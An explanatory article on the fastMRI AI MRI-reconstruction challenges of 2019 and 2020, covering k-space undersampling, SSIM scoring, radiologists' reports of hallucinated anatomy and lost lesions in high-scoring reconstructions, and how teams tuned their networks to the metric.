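# The fastMRI reconstruction challenges and hallucinated anatomy in AI-reconstructed MRI scans

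## How does AI speed up MRI, and how did the fastMRI challenges judge it?

In 2019 and 2020, NYU Langone Health, a New York medical centre, and Facebook AI ran two public competitions called fastMRI. Teams reconstructed magnetic resonance images from a quarter or an eighth of the usual scan data. The organisers used an automatic similarity score to pick the finalists, and radiologists then found that some high-scoring images contained false structures or omitted real abnormalities. Such a reconstruction can look sharp and still mislead the doctor who reads it.

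An MRI examination can easily take more than half an hour. According to *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018), the paper that released the project's data, this means that each scanner serves fewer patients, patients are uncomfortable, movement spoils images, and prices are high. The organisers aimed to make scans up to ten times faster, according to Facebook AI's *Results of the first fastMRI image reconstruction challenge*.

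### k-space and the missing lines

An MRI scanner applies changing magnetic fields, the tissue emits a radio signal, and a receiver coil (in effect an antenna placed close to the knee or head) records it. Each recorded value gives the strength of one spatial frequency, which is like a pattern of stripes with a certain width and direction. The grid of all these values is called k-space. Its centre holds the low frequencies, which carry broad shapes and overall contrast, while edges and fine detail depend on the outer parts. An inverse Fourier transform turns a full k-space into an image by adding up all the stripe patterns at their measured strengths.

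Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2021) explain in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* that the scanner collects k-space line by line, at a pace set by its magnetic-field hardware. The main way to shorten the scan is therefore to collect fewer lines. An acceleration factor of 4X means collecting a quarter of the lines, and 8X an eighth. Stopping at a lower maximum frequency saves lines but blurs the image. Skipping lines throughout the range instead produces aliasing under a plain inverse Fourier transform, with shifted copies of the anatomy overlapping. Both challenges used this second method but kept every line in a central block of k-space, which made up 8% of all lines at 4X and 4% at 8X.

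In symbols, the measurement is

y = Ax + noise

where x is the image written as a list of pixel values, y is the list of measurements, and A stands for everything the scanner does in between: it weights the image by the sensitivity of each coil, takes the Fourier transform and drops the lines that nobody collected. The null space of A is the set of all images z for which Az = 0. Adding such a z to x changes the picture and leaves the predicted measurements exactly as they were, because A(x + z) = Ax.

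With a single coil, the null space consists of every image made up only of frequencies on the skipped lines. A slice of 320 by 320 pixels at 4X has 102,400 unknown values and 25,600 measured ones, which leaves a null space of 76,800 dimensions. *The troublesome kernel* (2020), a mathematical paper on problems of this type, notes that any A with fewer measurements than unknowns must have a null space of at least one dimension. Infinitely many images then match the same data.

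The 2019 knee scans used 15 coils, so even at 8X there were nearly two measurements for every pixel. *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020), the organisers' report on that year's challenge, describes the system as overdetermined but still ill-posed, because the coils do not provide independent information. Some components of the image contribute so little to the measurements that noise obscures them. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) defines a "generalized null space" that includes these components. The singular value decomposition of A sorts the image into components by how strongly each one affects the measurements, and those below a chosen threshold are assigned to the generalized null space. Recovering such a component from the data alone would mean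 dividing its measured contribution by a very small number, which would also magnify the noise.

Those components must come from a prior, which is what the method assumes or has learned about how such images usually look. A wrong prior can produce a hallucination, a plausible structure that an image from the full scan does not show, including normal-looking tissue in place of an abnormality. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove that better engineering cannot remove this risk entirely. Their feasible set contains all realistic images compatible with one measurement, allowing for noise. A method whose outputs are realistic and agree with the data cannot insert a false detail larger than the width of the widest feasible set. But any method that reacts too little to noise, or whose data-consistent answers cluster too tightly, will introduce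 some small false details.

### What fills the gap

Parallel imaging, which dates from the 1990s, gets extra measurements from several receiver coils. Each coil is most sensitive to the tissue nearest to it, so the overlapping copies of the anatomy have different weights in each coil's image, and software can use those differences to separate them. The software needs a map of each coil's sensitivity, which it can estimate from the fully sampled centre of k-space. Noise grows as the scanner skips more lines, and Zbontar and colleagues put the usual clinical limit at a two- to threefold speedup.

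Compressed sensing came to MRI in the following decade and adds an assumption that experts write down by hand: medical images are compressible, so that in a suitable representation most of their coefficients are close to zero. The method looks for the image x that minimises

½‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

‖Ax − y‖² measures disagreement with the data, R(x) penalises images that break the assumption, and λ sets the balance between them. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the jumps in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Skipping lines at random helps because the aliasing then resembles noise, which the penalty suppresses, rather than ghost copies of the knee. However, penalising total variation also tends to remove real detail.

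A learned prior replaces the hand-written penalty with a neural network. Developers train the network on many pairs of undersampled data and full images, and it learns to reproduce the regularities of those scans. This prior is richer than "few jumps in brightness". In *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025) argue that hand-made assumptions are too simple to capture how MR images really vary. They also note that nobody has written down the learned assumption, which complicates clinical validation. Bhadra and colleagues worry especially about abnormalities that even a large training set does not contain.

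Most leading entries in both years were unrolled networks, which turn an iterative algorithm like those used in compressed sensing into a fixed number of steps that are trained together. *End-to-End Variational Networks for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (Sriram, Zbontar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design behind the organisers' baseline for 2020. The network starts from the measured k-space y and applies this update 12 times: k_new = k − ηM(k − y) + G(k). Here k is the current estimate of the full k-space, and M keeps the collected lines and sets all others to zero. The term with M therefore pulls the collected lines back towards their measured values by a learned amount η. The learned correction G combines the coils into one image, passes it through a convolutional network and converts the result back to k-space. On the skipped lines the term with M is zero, so only G changes them,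 and the measured data don't directly constrain the result there.

### The score and the reference image

The organisers needed a number that could rank thousands of images automatically. In 2018 Zbontar and colleagues had recommended normalised mean square error, which averages squared pixel differences, as the primary measure, while warning that it favours smooth images over sharp ones. For the competitions the organisers ranked entries by SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares small windows of pixels instead of single ones. For one window of the reconstruction (subscript 1) and the same window of the reference image (subscript 2),

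SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

- μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightnesses of the two windows. The factors containing them give 1 when the averages are equal and less when they differ.
- σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, which express contrast within each window, and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which expresses whether the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The factors containing them give 1 only if the windows vary equally strongly and in step. A flat patch where the reference has texture scores close to 0.
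- c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable where a window is nearly black or nearly uniform. In 2019 they were (0.01L)² and (0.03L)², with L the largest value in the reference volume.

The score is the average over all positions of a 7-by-7-pixel window that slides across the whole image, and it cannot exceed 1. Several finalists in 2020 also trained their networks to maximise it.

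The reference image, which the challenge reports call ground truth, came from the fully sampled scan by the root-sum-of-squares method. This method applies the inverse Fourier transform to each coil's data separately, squares the magnitude of every pixel, adds the squares across coils and takes the square root. The organisers liked it because it needs no coil sensitivity maps and so does not favour teams that estimate those maps in a particular way. However, magnitudes are never negative, so noise from the different coils adds up instead of cancelling, and the air around the head, which should be black, appears as grey grain. Muckley and colleagues acknowledge that their score treated this grain as truth and that any deviation from it influenced the ranking. They had discussed other methods before the 2020 competition but could not agree on one.

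### The two competitions

The basic procedure was the same in both years. Teams trained on complete scans, downloaded undersampled data whose complete versions the organisers kept to themselves, and uploaded their reconstructions. SSIM then selected the finalists for the radiologists. Knoll and colleagues and Muckley and colleagues give the particulars:

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,594 knee exams | 7,299 brain scans, 894 of them held back for evaluation |
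| Scanners | Siemens | Siemens, plus GE and Philips in the Transfer track |
| Tracks | Multi-coil 4X, multi-coil 8X, single-coil 4X | Multi-coil 4X, multi-coil 8X, Transfer 4X |
| Pattern of collected lines outside the centre | Random | Nearly even spacing |
| Submission window | 5 to 19 September | 1 to 15 October |
| Submissions | 33 | 19, from eight groups |
| Finalists by SSIM | Top four per track | Top three per track |
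| Readers | Seven radiologists | Six radiologists |
| Cases | Five, drawn at random | Six per track, chosen by a neuroradiologist |
| What readers ranked | Overall image quality | Depiction of pathology |
| Announcement of winners | 14 December | 12 December |

The organisers included a single-coil track in 2019 to attract people from outside medical imaging. Handling raw data from many coils is the hardest part for a newcomer, so they merged the coils into one simulated channel, and 17 of the 33 submissions went to this track. Hospitals rarely scan with one coil, and the organisers dropped the track in 2020. Knoll and colleagues did not expect clinically acceptable images from the 8X track, which they included to see how the methods would fail at that speed.

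In 2019, seven radiologists each looked at 1,840 images and ranked the four finalists in each track, and the average rank decided the winner. They also graded artifacts, sharpness, contrast-to-noise ratio and diagnostic confidence from 1 (best) to 4, but these grades did not directly determine the result. The organisers acknowledged that a ranking by overall quality depends partly on taste, and that a pleasing image may still hide the injury the scan was meant to find, such as torn cartilage. Knoll and colleagues write that a more objective test would have had the radiologists make a diagnosis from each reconstruction, without knowing its source, and then compared it with the diagnosis from the full scan. An interchangeability study does something similar. The organisers judged such a test infeasible because the readers were volunteers with limited time.

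In 2020, readers still ranked images, but by how well each showed the abnormality, which the organisers hoped would tie the result more closely to clinical practice. Facebook AI told entrants in *The 2020 fastMRI challenge opens for submissions on October 1* (2020) that the panel would assess how useful their images were for diagnosis as well as how accurate. To suit this criterion, a neuroradiologist picked scans with tumours, strokes, white matter lesions, surgical cavities and other findings, along with some normal and age-related changes, favouring subtle abnormalities for the 4X track and more obvious ones for 8X. The 2020 rankings are therefore better evidence on lost or altered pathology than the earlier rankings, although six hand-picked cases per track are too few to estimate how often such errors occur.

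The Transfer track answered another complaint about the 2019 challenge. All the knee data had come from one manufacturer's scanners at one institution, so a high score could not show that a method would work at another hospital. Teams could now train only on the fastMRI data, from Siemens machines, and then had to reconstruct 211 scans from GE machines and 118 from Philips machines. The organisers had announced only that the data would come "from another vendor" and named the two companies when the competition opened. The GE files were harder to work with because the scanner had automatically discarded extra samples along each line that the Siemens and Philips files retained. The Philips scans came from volunteers and showed no disease, so the readers ranked how well the reconstructions depicted small age-related changes.

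In both years, radiologists saw only entries that scored high enough on SSIM, so the results do not show whether a lower-scoring method preserved abnormalities better. The radiologists also had the reference image for comparison, so they could recognise an invented vessel or a missing lesion. In ordinary practice, a radiologist has only the accelerated scan and cannot make this comparison.

All the undersampling was retrospective, meaning the organisers took complete scans and deleted lines afterwards. They did this because a patient may move between a slow scan and a fast one, and the two images would then differ for reasons unrelated to the reconstruction. But a scanner that really skips lines may also collect the remaining ones at different moments as the signal fades, and deleting lines afterwards does not reproduce that effect. Muckley and colleagues add that their nearly even line pattern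 differed slightly from the one MRI machines use, so the networks would probably need further training before they could handle clinical data. They recommend confirming the results with prospective undersampling, in which the scanner never collects the missing lines, before anyone uses the methods on patients.

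## What did radiologists find in the top-scoring images?

In 2019, the four finalists in the multi-coil 4X track had nearly identical average SSIMs of 0.927 or 0.928. Knoll and colleagues show a slice from this track whose reference image contains a subtle subchondral osteophyte, a small bony outgrowth beneath the joint cartilage. None of the four reconstructions shows it. In the 8X track, where the finalists scored between 0.898 and 0.901, the published example is a tear in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage between the thigh bone and the shin bone. A finding like this can determine whether a patient has surgery, but none of the four entries showed the tear clearly enough to identify it.

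The neural networks may not have been at fault, because the osteophyte also disappeared when the organisers reconstructed the same 4X data with a conventional method that combined parallel imaging and compressed sensing. They had given this method an unfair advantage by tuning it to each example for the highest possible SSIM, which requires the full scan. They suggest that any method might have lost such a faint detail at that acceleration. One conventional method on one slice is not enough to show whether they are right, and they accept that the loss matters for clinical use whatever its cause. Muckley and colleagues later wrote that entries in the 2019 challenge began to miss pathology at 8X, but the osteophyte was already missing at 4X.

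Ranking the finalists cannot reveal an error they all share, because one of them still comes first. The radiologists also graded their diagnostic confidence from 1 (best) to 4, and the finalists' average grades ranged from 1.86 to 2.00 at 4X and from 2.29 to 3.14 at 8X. These averages cover all the cases, so they do not show how confident the radiologists were about the slice with the osteophyte.

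Knoll and colleagues also found some reassuring results. One 8X case contained a metal implant, which distorts the image around it, and none of the four entries deteriorated, although many people in the field had feared that networks would fail unpredictably on unusual scans. Within each track, all four finalists had their lowest SSIM on the same scan, and these scans were noisy rather than anatomically odd. The 8X entries also did not invent structures that a radiologist could mistake for disease. However, no finalist used a generative adversarial network, which learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Experts consider this design the most likely to invent structures.

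### Did the readers agree with SSIM in 2019?

Where the radiologists had a clear favourite, it was the entry with the highest SSIM in its track. In the 8X track, five of the seven radiologists ranked the entry from Philips and Leiden University Medical Center first, and the other two ranked it second. An entry from the University of Amsterdam did equally well in the single-coil track. Ranking the single-coil finalists by normalised mean square error, however, nearly reversed the radiologists' order.

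Scores were also much higher with the extra coils. The best single-coil entry scored 0.754 at 4X, while the worst multi-coil entry scored 0.874 at 8X, which uses half as many lines.

The seven radiologists disagreed sharply about the four entries in the multi-coil 4X track. Two entries tied for first place with an average rank of 2.285, and the other two tied at 2.714. Three radiologists ranked one of the lower-placed entries best, and the other four ranked it worst. In a 4X example published by Facebook AI, the radiologists ranked the image with the highest SSIM third and the image with the fourth-highest SSIM first.

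Knoll and colleagues conclude that the four entries were probably equal in quality, as their scores indicated, and that personal taste decided their ranking. This is a reasonable reading of the 4X results, but entries with equal scores were not always equal in quality. At 8X, an entry from a team called AM matched the winner's SSIM of 0.901 to three decimal places, but the radiologists gave it an average rank of 3.000, compared with 1.286 for the winner.

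### The 2020 rankings

In 2020, AIRS Medical, a South Korean company, came first in all three tracks, both on SSIM and in the radiologists' rankings, which were now based on how well each image showed the abnormality. The other finalists were Neurospin, from the French research organisation CEA; ATB, from Yonsei University in Seoul; MRRecon, from Siemens Healthineers; and ResoNNance, from Dutch university hospitals.

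| Track | Team | Mean SSIM | Mean radiologist rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4X | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 |
| 4X | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 |
| 4X | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 |
| 8X | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 |
| 8X | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 |
| 8X | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 |
| Transfer 4X | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 |
| Transfer 4X | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 |
| Transfer 4X | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 |

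In 16 of the 18 cases that the radiologists judged, the finalist with the highest SSIM also got their best rating. Muckley and colleagues found a similar relation for PSNR and normalised mean square error. The radiologists' ranking differed from the SSIM ranking only in second and third place at 4X and 8X. They slightly preferred Neurospin to ATB, although ATB's SSIM was higher by 0.001 at 4X and 0.002 at 8X. Neurospin therefore officially took second place in both tracks, which its parent institute, CEA-Joliot, celebrated in *Facebook challenge in AI* (2020).

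The organisers also measured how far the six readers agreed with one another, using Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W. SSIM plays no part in this number. For each case, one adds up the ranks that each entry received. With six readers, three entries and no ties, the average total is 12, and

W = S/72

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the three totals and 12. If all six readers choose the same order, the totals are 6, 12 and 18, so S is 72 and W is 1. If their preferences cancel out completely, every total is 12 and W is 0. The average over the cases was 0.457 at 4X, 0.386 at 8X and 0.781 in the Transfer track.

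W can be low because the readers had conflicting standards or because the images were nearly identical, which left little basis for ranking them. The second explanation fits much of the 4X track. Several radiologists saw no major difference in how the three entries showed the abnormality, and when the organisers reviewed the cases with the most disagreement, they found that the main abnormalities were usually about equally clear in all three.

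Muckley and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement at 4X and 8X to the close contest between Neurospin and ATB, but the readers must also have disagreed about first place or declared a tie in some cases. If all six had put AIRS Medical first and split evenly over the other two, the rank totals would have been 6, 15 and 15, and W would still have been 0.75.

SSIM was a poorer guide to quality across different types of scan. The entries usually scored highest on T1 post-contrast images, taken after an injection that makes some tissues brighter, and lowest on FLAIR images, in which the signal from fluid is suppressed. At 4X, AIRS Medical averaged 0.969 on T1 post-contrast images and 0.930 on FLAIR. Yet Muckley and colleagues judged the FLAIR reconstructions better than the post-contrast ones, where artifacts were more of a problem. In *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference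 Image Quality*, Breger, Biguri and colleagues (2025) ran Neurospin's network and the organisers' baseline on fastMRI brain data and found that some blurrier images scored better than visibly cleaner ones.

### Invented anatomy

Muckley and colleagues illustrate one hallucination from each track:

- At 4X, Neurospin's reconstruction contained a blood vessel that did not exist. The organisers think that surgical staples may have caused it, because metal disturbs the magnetic field around it and so distorts the image.
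- At 8X, ATB's reconstruction contained a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain. It also blurred the edge of a tumour lying outside the brain tissue.
- In the Transfer track, ResoNNance's reconstruction contained a false sulcus, which is a groove in the surface of the brain, or possibly a false vessel.

These images had high SSIM scores. In another 4X example, ATB and Neurospin exaggerated a region of magnetic distortion and added a few false vessels between it and the wall of a ventricle, one of the brain's fluid-filled cavities. In *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Brain Reconstruction Challenge*, a conference abstract on the same competition, Riemenschneider, Muckley and colleagues attribute such false vessels to aliasing, in which displaced traces of the distorted region appeared elsewhere in the image and looked like vessels. They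 explain the false sulcus in a similar way.

According to Muckley and colleagues, at least one such error began when an intermediate layer of the network produced an artifact, which later layers turned into something that resembled normal anatomy. They published no images from the intermediate layers, so this is their interpretation of the final image. It is plausible because the later layers have learned from thousands of scans what a brain usually looks like, and a faint stray line looks more like a vessel than like anything else in those scans.

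The same tendency can alter a real abnormality. Muckley and colleagues write that some models changed an abnormality into a more normal structure, such as a sulcus or a vessel. This is more dangerous than an obvious artifact, because a radiologist who sees ghost copies of the skull or heavy streaks knows the image is faulty and can distrust that area or repeat the scan. When a lesion has become a normal-looking groove, the radiologist has no such clue and may report a healthy brain. Riemenschneider and colleagues make a related point about their own 8X example, where the aliasing was so severe that the image was more obviously unusable than the others.

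The structures that the networks added mostly resembled normal anatomy, so the published examples don't support the broader claim that AI invents tumours. None of the three main captions identifies a specific lesion that a network replaced with healthy tissue, although the text reports that this happened. A false vessel or cleft can still mislead someone reading the scan, particularly next to a tumour or surgical site.

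The radiologists saw three entries for each of 18 cases, or 54 reconstructed scans, but the organisers did not publish how many contained a false structure. Riemenschneider and colleagues say only that anatomy-like hallucinations appeared "to a small degree in all tracks".

None of the three main examples came from the winner, AIRS Medical, and neither did the vessel-like artifacts described in the abstract. However, nobody reported that the winner's images were free of hallucinations. AIRS Medical's network was the only one to start from a conventional parallel-imaging estimate of the missing lines, but the organisers did not test whether this made hallucinations less likely.

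Network size does not seem to explain the errors. Neurospin's network had 155 million parameters, ATB's had 21 million and ResoNNance's had 841,000, and all three produced false structures. Poor scores on the usual measures do not seem to explain the errors either. *XPDNet for MRI Reconstruction* (2020), the Neurospin team's paper on its network, places the network among the best on PSNR and normalised mean square error for both knees and brains, at 4X and at 8X.

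These findings do not necessarily contradict the 2019 report, in which the organisers saw no invented disease at 8X. In 2020 the networks mostly invented normal structures, which is a different error, and the readers were now comparing particular abnormalities with the reference image. The nearly even line spacing used in 2020 also tends to produce more distinct ghost copies than the random pattern used in 2019, which may have made false vessels more likely. The organisers did not run the same networks on both patterns to test this.

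### The 8X and Transfer tracks

The readers were fairly satisfied with the 4X images from Siemens scans. The T2 and FLAIR images had few artifacts, and the main complaint about the post-contrast images was a mild smoothing of the white matter. Opinion was much worse in the other two tracks, where several radiologists commented that none of the submitted images would be acceptable. Muckley and colleagues do not say how many radiologists said this, and elsewhere they describe the readers more mildly as hesitant about some 8X cases.

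The 8X reconstructions smoothed away fine detail in every type of scan. AIRS Medical's reconstruction preserved more detail in one tumour than its rivals' did, especially around the edge. The FLAIR images also had horizontal bands, which networks tend to produce when the scanner skips lines in only one direction.

Some of the readers' comments were more negative than their average grades would suggest. On a scale where 3 meant a fault would affect diagnostic quality, AIRS Medical's 8X images averaged 1.67 for artifacts, 1.89 for sharpness and 1.94 for contrast-to-noise ratio. An average can look good even if a few images are unusable or a reader objects to something outside the three categories.

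Much of the trouble in the Transfer track arose because the GE files lacked the extra samples that widen the field of view along each line, which software normally crops later. A network trained on Siemens files therefore received data in an unfamiliar format, although the GE machine had measured the signal in much the same way. Muckley and colleagues had seen this difference lower a model's SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4 if uncorrected, and they write that it made many models useless in this track without modification.

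The GE images also had different contrast because the GE FLAIR scans were T1-based, while the Siemens and Philips ones were T2-based. The relative brightness of the same tissues differs between these two types of scan, so what the networks had learned about how FLAIR images look was partly wrong for the GE scans. The organisers saw no straightforward way to correct for this.

ResoNNance's published GE images contained artifacts that were much weaker in its Philips image. Its average artifact grade for the track was 3.08, beyond the point at which diagnosis suffers. Even AIRS Medical had trouble with plain T1 images, where its average SSIM was 0.902, compared with 0.946 for MRRecon and 0.936 for ResoNNance.

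The radiologists agreed with one another more in the Transfer track than in any other, and their ranking matched the SSIM ranking exactly. Several of them still would not have accepted any of the images, including the winner's. SSIM was fairly good at picking the best of the entries, but a high score did not guarantee that an image was safe to use for a diagnosis.

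## Why did SSIM miss these errors, and did teams optimise for the score?

The images with false vessels and grooves scored well mainly because SSIM is an average. The score drops in 7-by-7-pixel windows that include a false vessel, but a team's score is the mean over every window in every slice of every scan, and nearly all of those windows contain ordinary tissue or air.

### Small errors in a large average

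As an illustration, suppose a network invents a structure in a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, about 14 millimetres across on a typical brain scan, and SSIM in that patch falls from 0.96 to 0.30. The patch covers 400 of the 102,400 pixels in a 320-by-320 slice. Ignoring the windows that straddle its edge, the slice's mean SSIM falls by

(400 / 102,400) × (0.96 − 0.30) ≈ 0.0026

If the scan has 16 slices and only one is affected, its mean SSIM falls by about 0.00016. The gap between second and third place on SSIM in the 2020 4X track was 0.001, about six times as much. Each team's score was an average over 303 scans, so a team would have to make an error of this size in about 39% of all slices to lose 0.001.

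The SSIM formula also gives the same result if the two images are swapped. Erasing a real vessel therefore lowers the score as much as inventing the same vessel where there was none, and neither error lowers it more if it would change a diagnosis.

PSNR has the same weakness. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, a systematic review, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) give a formula for how much PSNR falls when a method erases a lesion:

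loss in decibels = 10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

Here f is the lesion's share of the total volume, and r is the average squared error inside the lesion divided by the average outside it. The formula follows from splitting the total error into the parts inside and outside the lesion. An infarct (tissue killed by a blocked blood vessel) of 100 cubic millimetres is about 6 millimetres across and takes up less than a ten-thousandth of the brain. With r = 100, erasing it lowers the score by about 0.03 dB.

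Mai and colleagues calculated this figure from an assumed error model, not from real reconstructions, and it depends heavily on r. At a PSNR of 40 dB, close to that of the 2019 finalists at 4X, the typical pixel error is 1% of the maximum brightness, so r = 100 describes a lesion that differs from its surroundings by 10% of the maximum. Erasing a lesion that differs by 30% would give r = 900 and lower the PSNR by about 0.27 dB. Erasing a conspicuous lesion therefore lowers the score much more than erasing a faint one, such as the subtle osteophyte that all four finalists lost in 2019.

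Herman, Roca and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Based Assessment for Neural Networks*, tested how well SSIM predicts what people can find in an image. They trained a U-Net, a common type of image-processing network, on 4,000 fastMRI brain images. Four observers tried to pick which of two reconstructions had a small blurred disk at its centre, 200 times for each setting. When the researchers kept every second line outside the centre of k-space, the observers chose correctly 91.6% of the time. When they kept every third line, this fell to 77.6%, although the average SSIM rose slightly, from 0.917 to 0.922. They calculated SSIM on images without the disk, so the experiment tests whether SSIM is a good guide to how many lines one can safely skip, not whether it falls when a particular lesion is lost.

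In *End-to-End AI-based MRI Reconstruction and Lesion Detection Pipeline* (2021), researchers ran an automatic lesion detector on knee images from several reconstruction methods. At 4X, SSIM did not differ significantly between slices where the detector found the lesion and slices where it missed the lesion. The detector may have missed some lesions for reasons unrelated to the reconstruction, but we would expect at least some difference if SSIM were a good guide to whether a lesion was still visible.

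### Why agreement with the scan data is not enough

Without a full scan, hospitals cannot calculate SSIM, but they could check whether the reconstruction agrees with the measurements. In the notation used earlier, with x̂ for the reconstruction, the relative disagreement is

‖Ax̂ − y‖ / ‖y‖

A large value reveals a problem, but a small one does not show that the anatomy is right. Mai and colleagues explain this by splitting the reconstruction into two parts:

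x̂ = A⁺Ax̂ + (I − A⁺A)x̂

A⁺, the pseudo-inverse of A, converts measurements back into an image without adding anything from the null space, and I, the identity, leaves an image unchanged. The second part lies entirely in the null space, so a network can add a vessel or remove a lesion there without changing the disagreement with the measurements. Even with many coils, a false structure made of weakly measured components can change that disagreement by less than the noise does.

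Most of the leading networks pull their output towards the measurements, so it is likely to agree closely with them whether or not the networks have filled in the unmeasured data correctly.

Bhadra and colleagues proposed examining the unmeasured part directly. Their null-space hallucination map compares that part of the reconstruction with the same part of the true image x:

(I − A⁺A)(x̂ − x)

The map shows where the prior supplied something wrong. Iagaru and colleagues point out that calculating it requires the true image, so researchers can use it to study a method on complete scans, but a radiologist cannot use it on a new patient. Even separating the null-space part of a reconstruction requires the raw k-space data and the coil sensitivities, which commercial scanner software does not export, according to Mai and colleagues.

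In May 2026, Iagaru and colleagues showed that blood vessels and a pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac near the centre of the brain, can disappear in this way. They took details such as these from some fastMRI brain images, removed the part of each detail that 8X measurements would register, and blended the rest into other images, which still looked realistic. When they simulated an 8X scan of each altered image and reconstructed it with a U-Net that the fastMRI organisers had supplied as a baseline, the vessels and the cyst did not appear.

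The test's design partly determined its result. The researchers chose details that left the measurements almost unchanged, so any method that doesn't overreact to small changes in the measurements would have produced almost the same image with or without them. If two different images give the same measurements, a method that returns a single answer must be wrong by at least half the difference between them for at least one of the two. The test is therefore stronger evidence of what an 8X scan fails to measure than of a fault in this network. It also simulated a single coil, and real scans with many coils would capture more information.

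By contrast, a larger abnormality, labelled as a mass, left a clear trace in the measurements, and removing that trace changed its appearance considerably. A method that agreed with the data could not have hidden the original mass, so checking for this agreement protects against some errors.

*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, February 2026) showed that tiny, deliberately designed changes to the input can also cause hallucinations that PSNR, normalised root mean square error and SSIM did not reliably detect.

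### Training for the score

All five finalist teams in 2020 trained their networks on some form of SSIM. Muckley and colleagues report that AIRS Medical, ATB and ResoNNance used SSIM itself as the loss, the quantity training tries to improve. Neurospin and MRRecon combined L1, the average absolute difference between pixels, with multi-scale SSIM, which compares the images at several resolutions. Neurospin gave multi-scale SSIM 98% of the weight.

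The Philips and Leiden team, which won the 8X track in 2019 and tied for first at 4X, had also chosen multi-scale SSIM as a training loss. The team's paper, *An Adaptive Intelligence Algorithm for Undersampled Knee MRI Reconstruction* (2020), compares this loss with four others, including mean squared error and L1. The team judged them by SSIM, normalised mean square error and PSNR, so the comparison does not show which loss best preserved torn cartilage or other abnormalities.

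The organisers had chosen SSIM to decide which teams reached the final, so optimising for it was not cheating. A difference of a few thousandths could decide whether the radiologists saw an entry. In the 2020 4X track, the top four teams all scored between 0.955 and 0.965, but only three could go through.

Some participants complained to the organisers that optimising for SSIM promotes smoothing and so conflicts with what radiologists need. A simplified calculation shows how SSIM can favour smoothing. Suppose the measurements determine half of the variance in a small window, and the other half is fine texture that the network cannot predict. If the network leaves out that texture, the factor of SSIM that compares contrast and structure is about 0.67. If it adds equally strong texture that looks realistic but does not match the reference, the factor falls to 0.50, so the smoother image scores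 higher even though it looks less like a real scan.

The radiologists' grades from 2019 also suggest that SSIM was not very sensitive to blur. At 8X, team AM's entry matched the winner's SSIM, but Knoll and colleagues report average sharpness grades of 2.29 for the winner and 3.29 for AM, where 1 is best. The two entries' artifact grades were much closer, at 1.71 for the winner and 1.86 for AM.

At 4X, the two joint winners got 2.29 for sharpness and the other two finalists got 3.00, where lower is better. The less sharp entries had fewer artifacts, with a grade of 2.00 compared with 2.57 and 2.71 for the winners. All four had very similar SSIM scores. The radiologists may have disagreed about them because they weighed blur against artifacts differently.

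Critics often object that scores like SSIM are poor measures of medical image quality. Knoll and colleagues replied that SSIM agreed with the radiologists' preferences in 2019. The radiologists were judging overall quality, so this agreement is only weak evidence that a high-scoring image contains every lesion.

### Copying the noise in the reference image

The clearest example of fitting to the score comes from holykspace, a team based mainly at Imperial College London that reached the final in both multi-coil tracks in 2019. Several of its networks used coil sensitivity maps, which produce a cleaner image than the root-sum-of-squares method used to make the official reference. On noisy scans, this difference was large enough to lower the score.

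Schlemper, Qin and colleagues (2019) describe their entry in a short paper, *Σ-net*. They added a "style transfer layer", an extra network trained on SSIM to make their images look like the official reference. They introduced it "exclusively for this challenge", and wrote that it had no practical relevance and made their original images look worse. They also filled the background with an estimate of the reference's average noise level.

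The team thought another version would suit the human eye best. After training, this version adjusted the network to each new patient's k-space data, which brought back texture and noise. On the fastMRI validation scans at 4X, its SSIM was 0.909, compared with 0.921 for the weighted combination of networks that the team developed for the challenge. The preference for the sharper images was the team's own, and a more textured image is not necessarily more accurate.

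In a longer paper, also called *Σ-net*, Hammernik, Schlemper and colleagues (2019) argue that the official reference forces a network to learn the noise of a particular scan. For their experiments, they replaced that reference with one that used coil sensitivity maps.

In 2020, a team called HungryGrads did the opposite of holykspace and set the air around the head to almost zero. This made no clinical difference, but Muckley and colleagues estimate that it lowered the team's SSIM by about 0.3, to between 0.4 and 0.5. The drop was so large because air fills much of each image, and a flat patch scores close to 0 where the reference has grain. It was more than a hundred times the drop that the invented structure in the earlier example caused in a single slice's score.

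The organisers then rescored all the entries with a mask that removed most of the background from both images. HungryGrads improved markedly but would still not have reached the final. The only change to the finalists would have been that ATB qualified in the Transfer track. The background noise therefore distorted the scores much more than the rankings, probably because most teams had trained on the same reference and learned to reproduce its noise.

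The organisers considered rescoring the entries against a less noisy reference, but decided that the results would not mean much because most networks had learned to imitate the noisy one.

### Did training on SSIM cause the hallucinations?

Teams reported that they optimised their networks for the score, but this may not have caused the false vessels or the lost lesions. Nobody has tested this on the challenge entries. A proper test would involve training the same network with several different losses and having radiologists count the errors in each version. The 2020 finalists' entries don't allow this comparison because all the teams used SSIM or a closely related measure, including AIRS Medical, whose images were not among the published examples of hallucinations.

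There is some reason to doubt the claim for invented structures. A false vessel lowers SSIM slightly, so training on SSIM slightly discourages it, and the calculation about texture suggests that the score favours leaving out uncertain detail. Iagaru and colleagues' proof that some false details are unavoidable also does not depend on any particular loss function. It is more plausible that training on SSIM did too little to prevent rare errors, since a mistake that barely changes the average score also has little influence on training.

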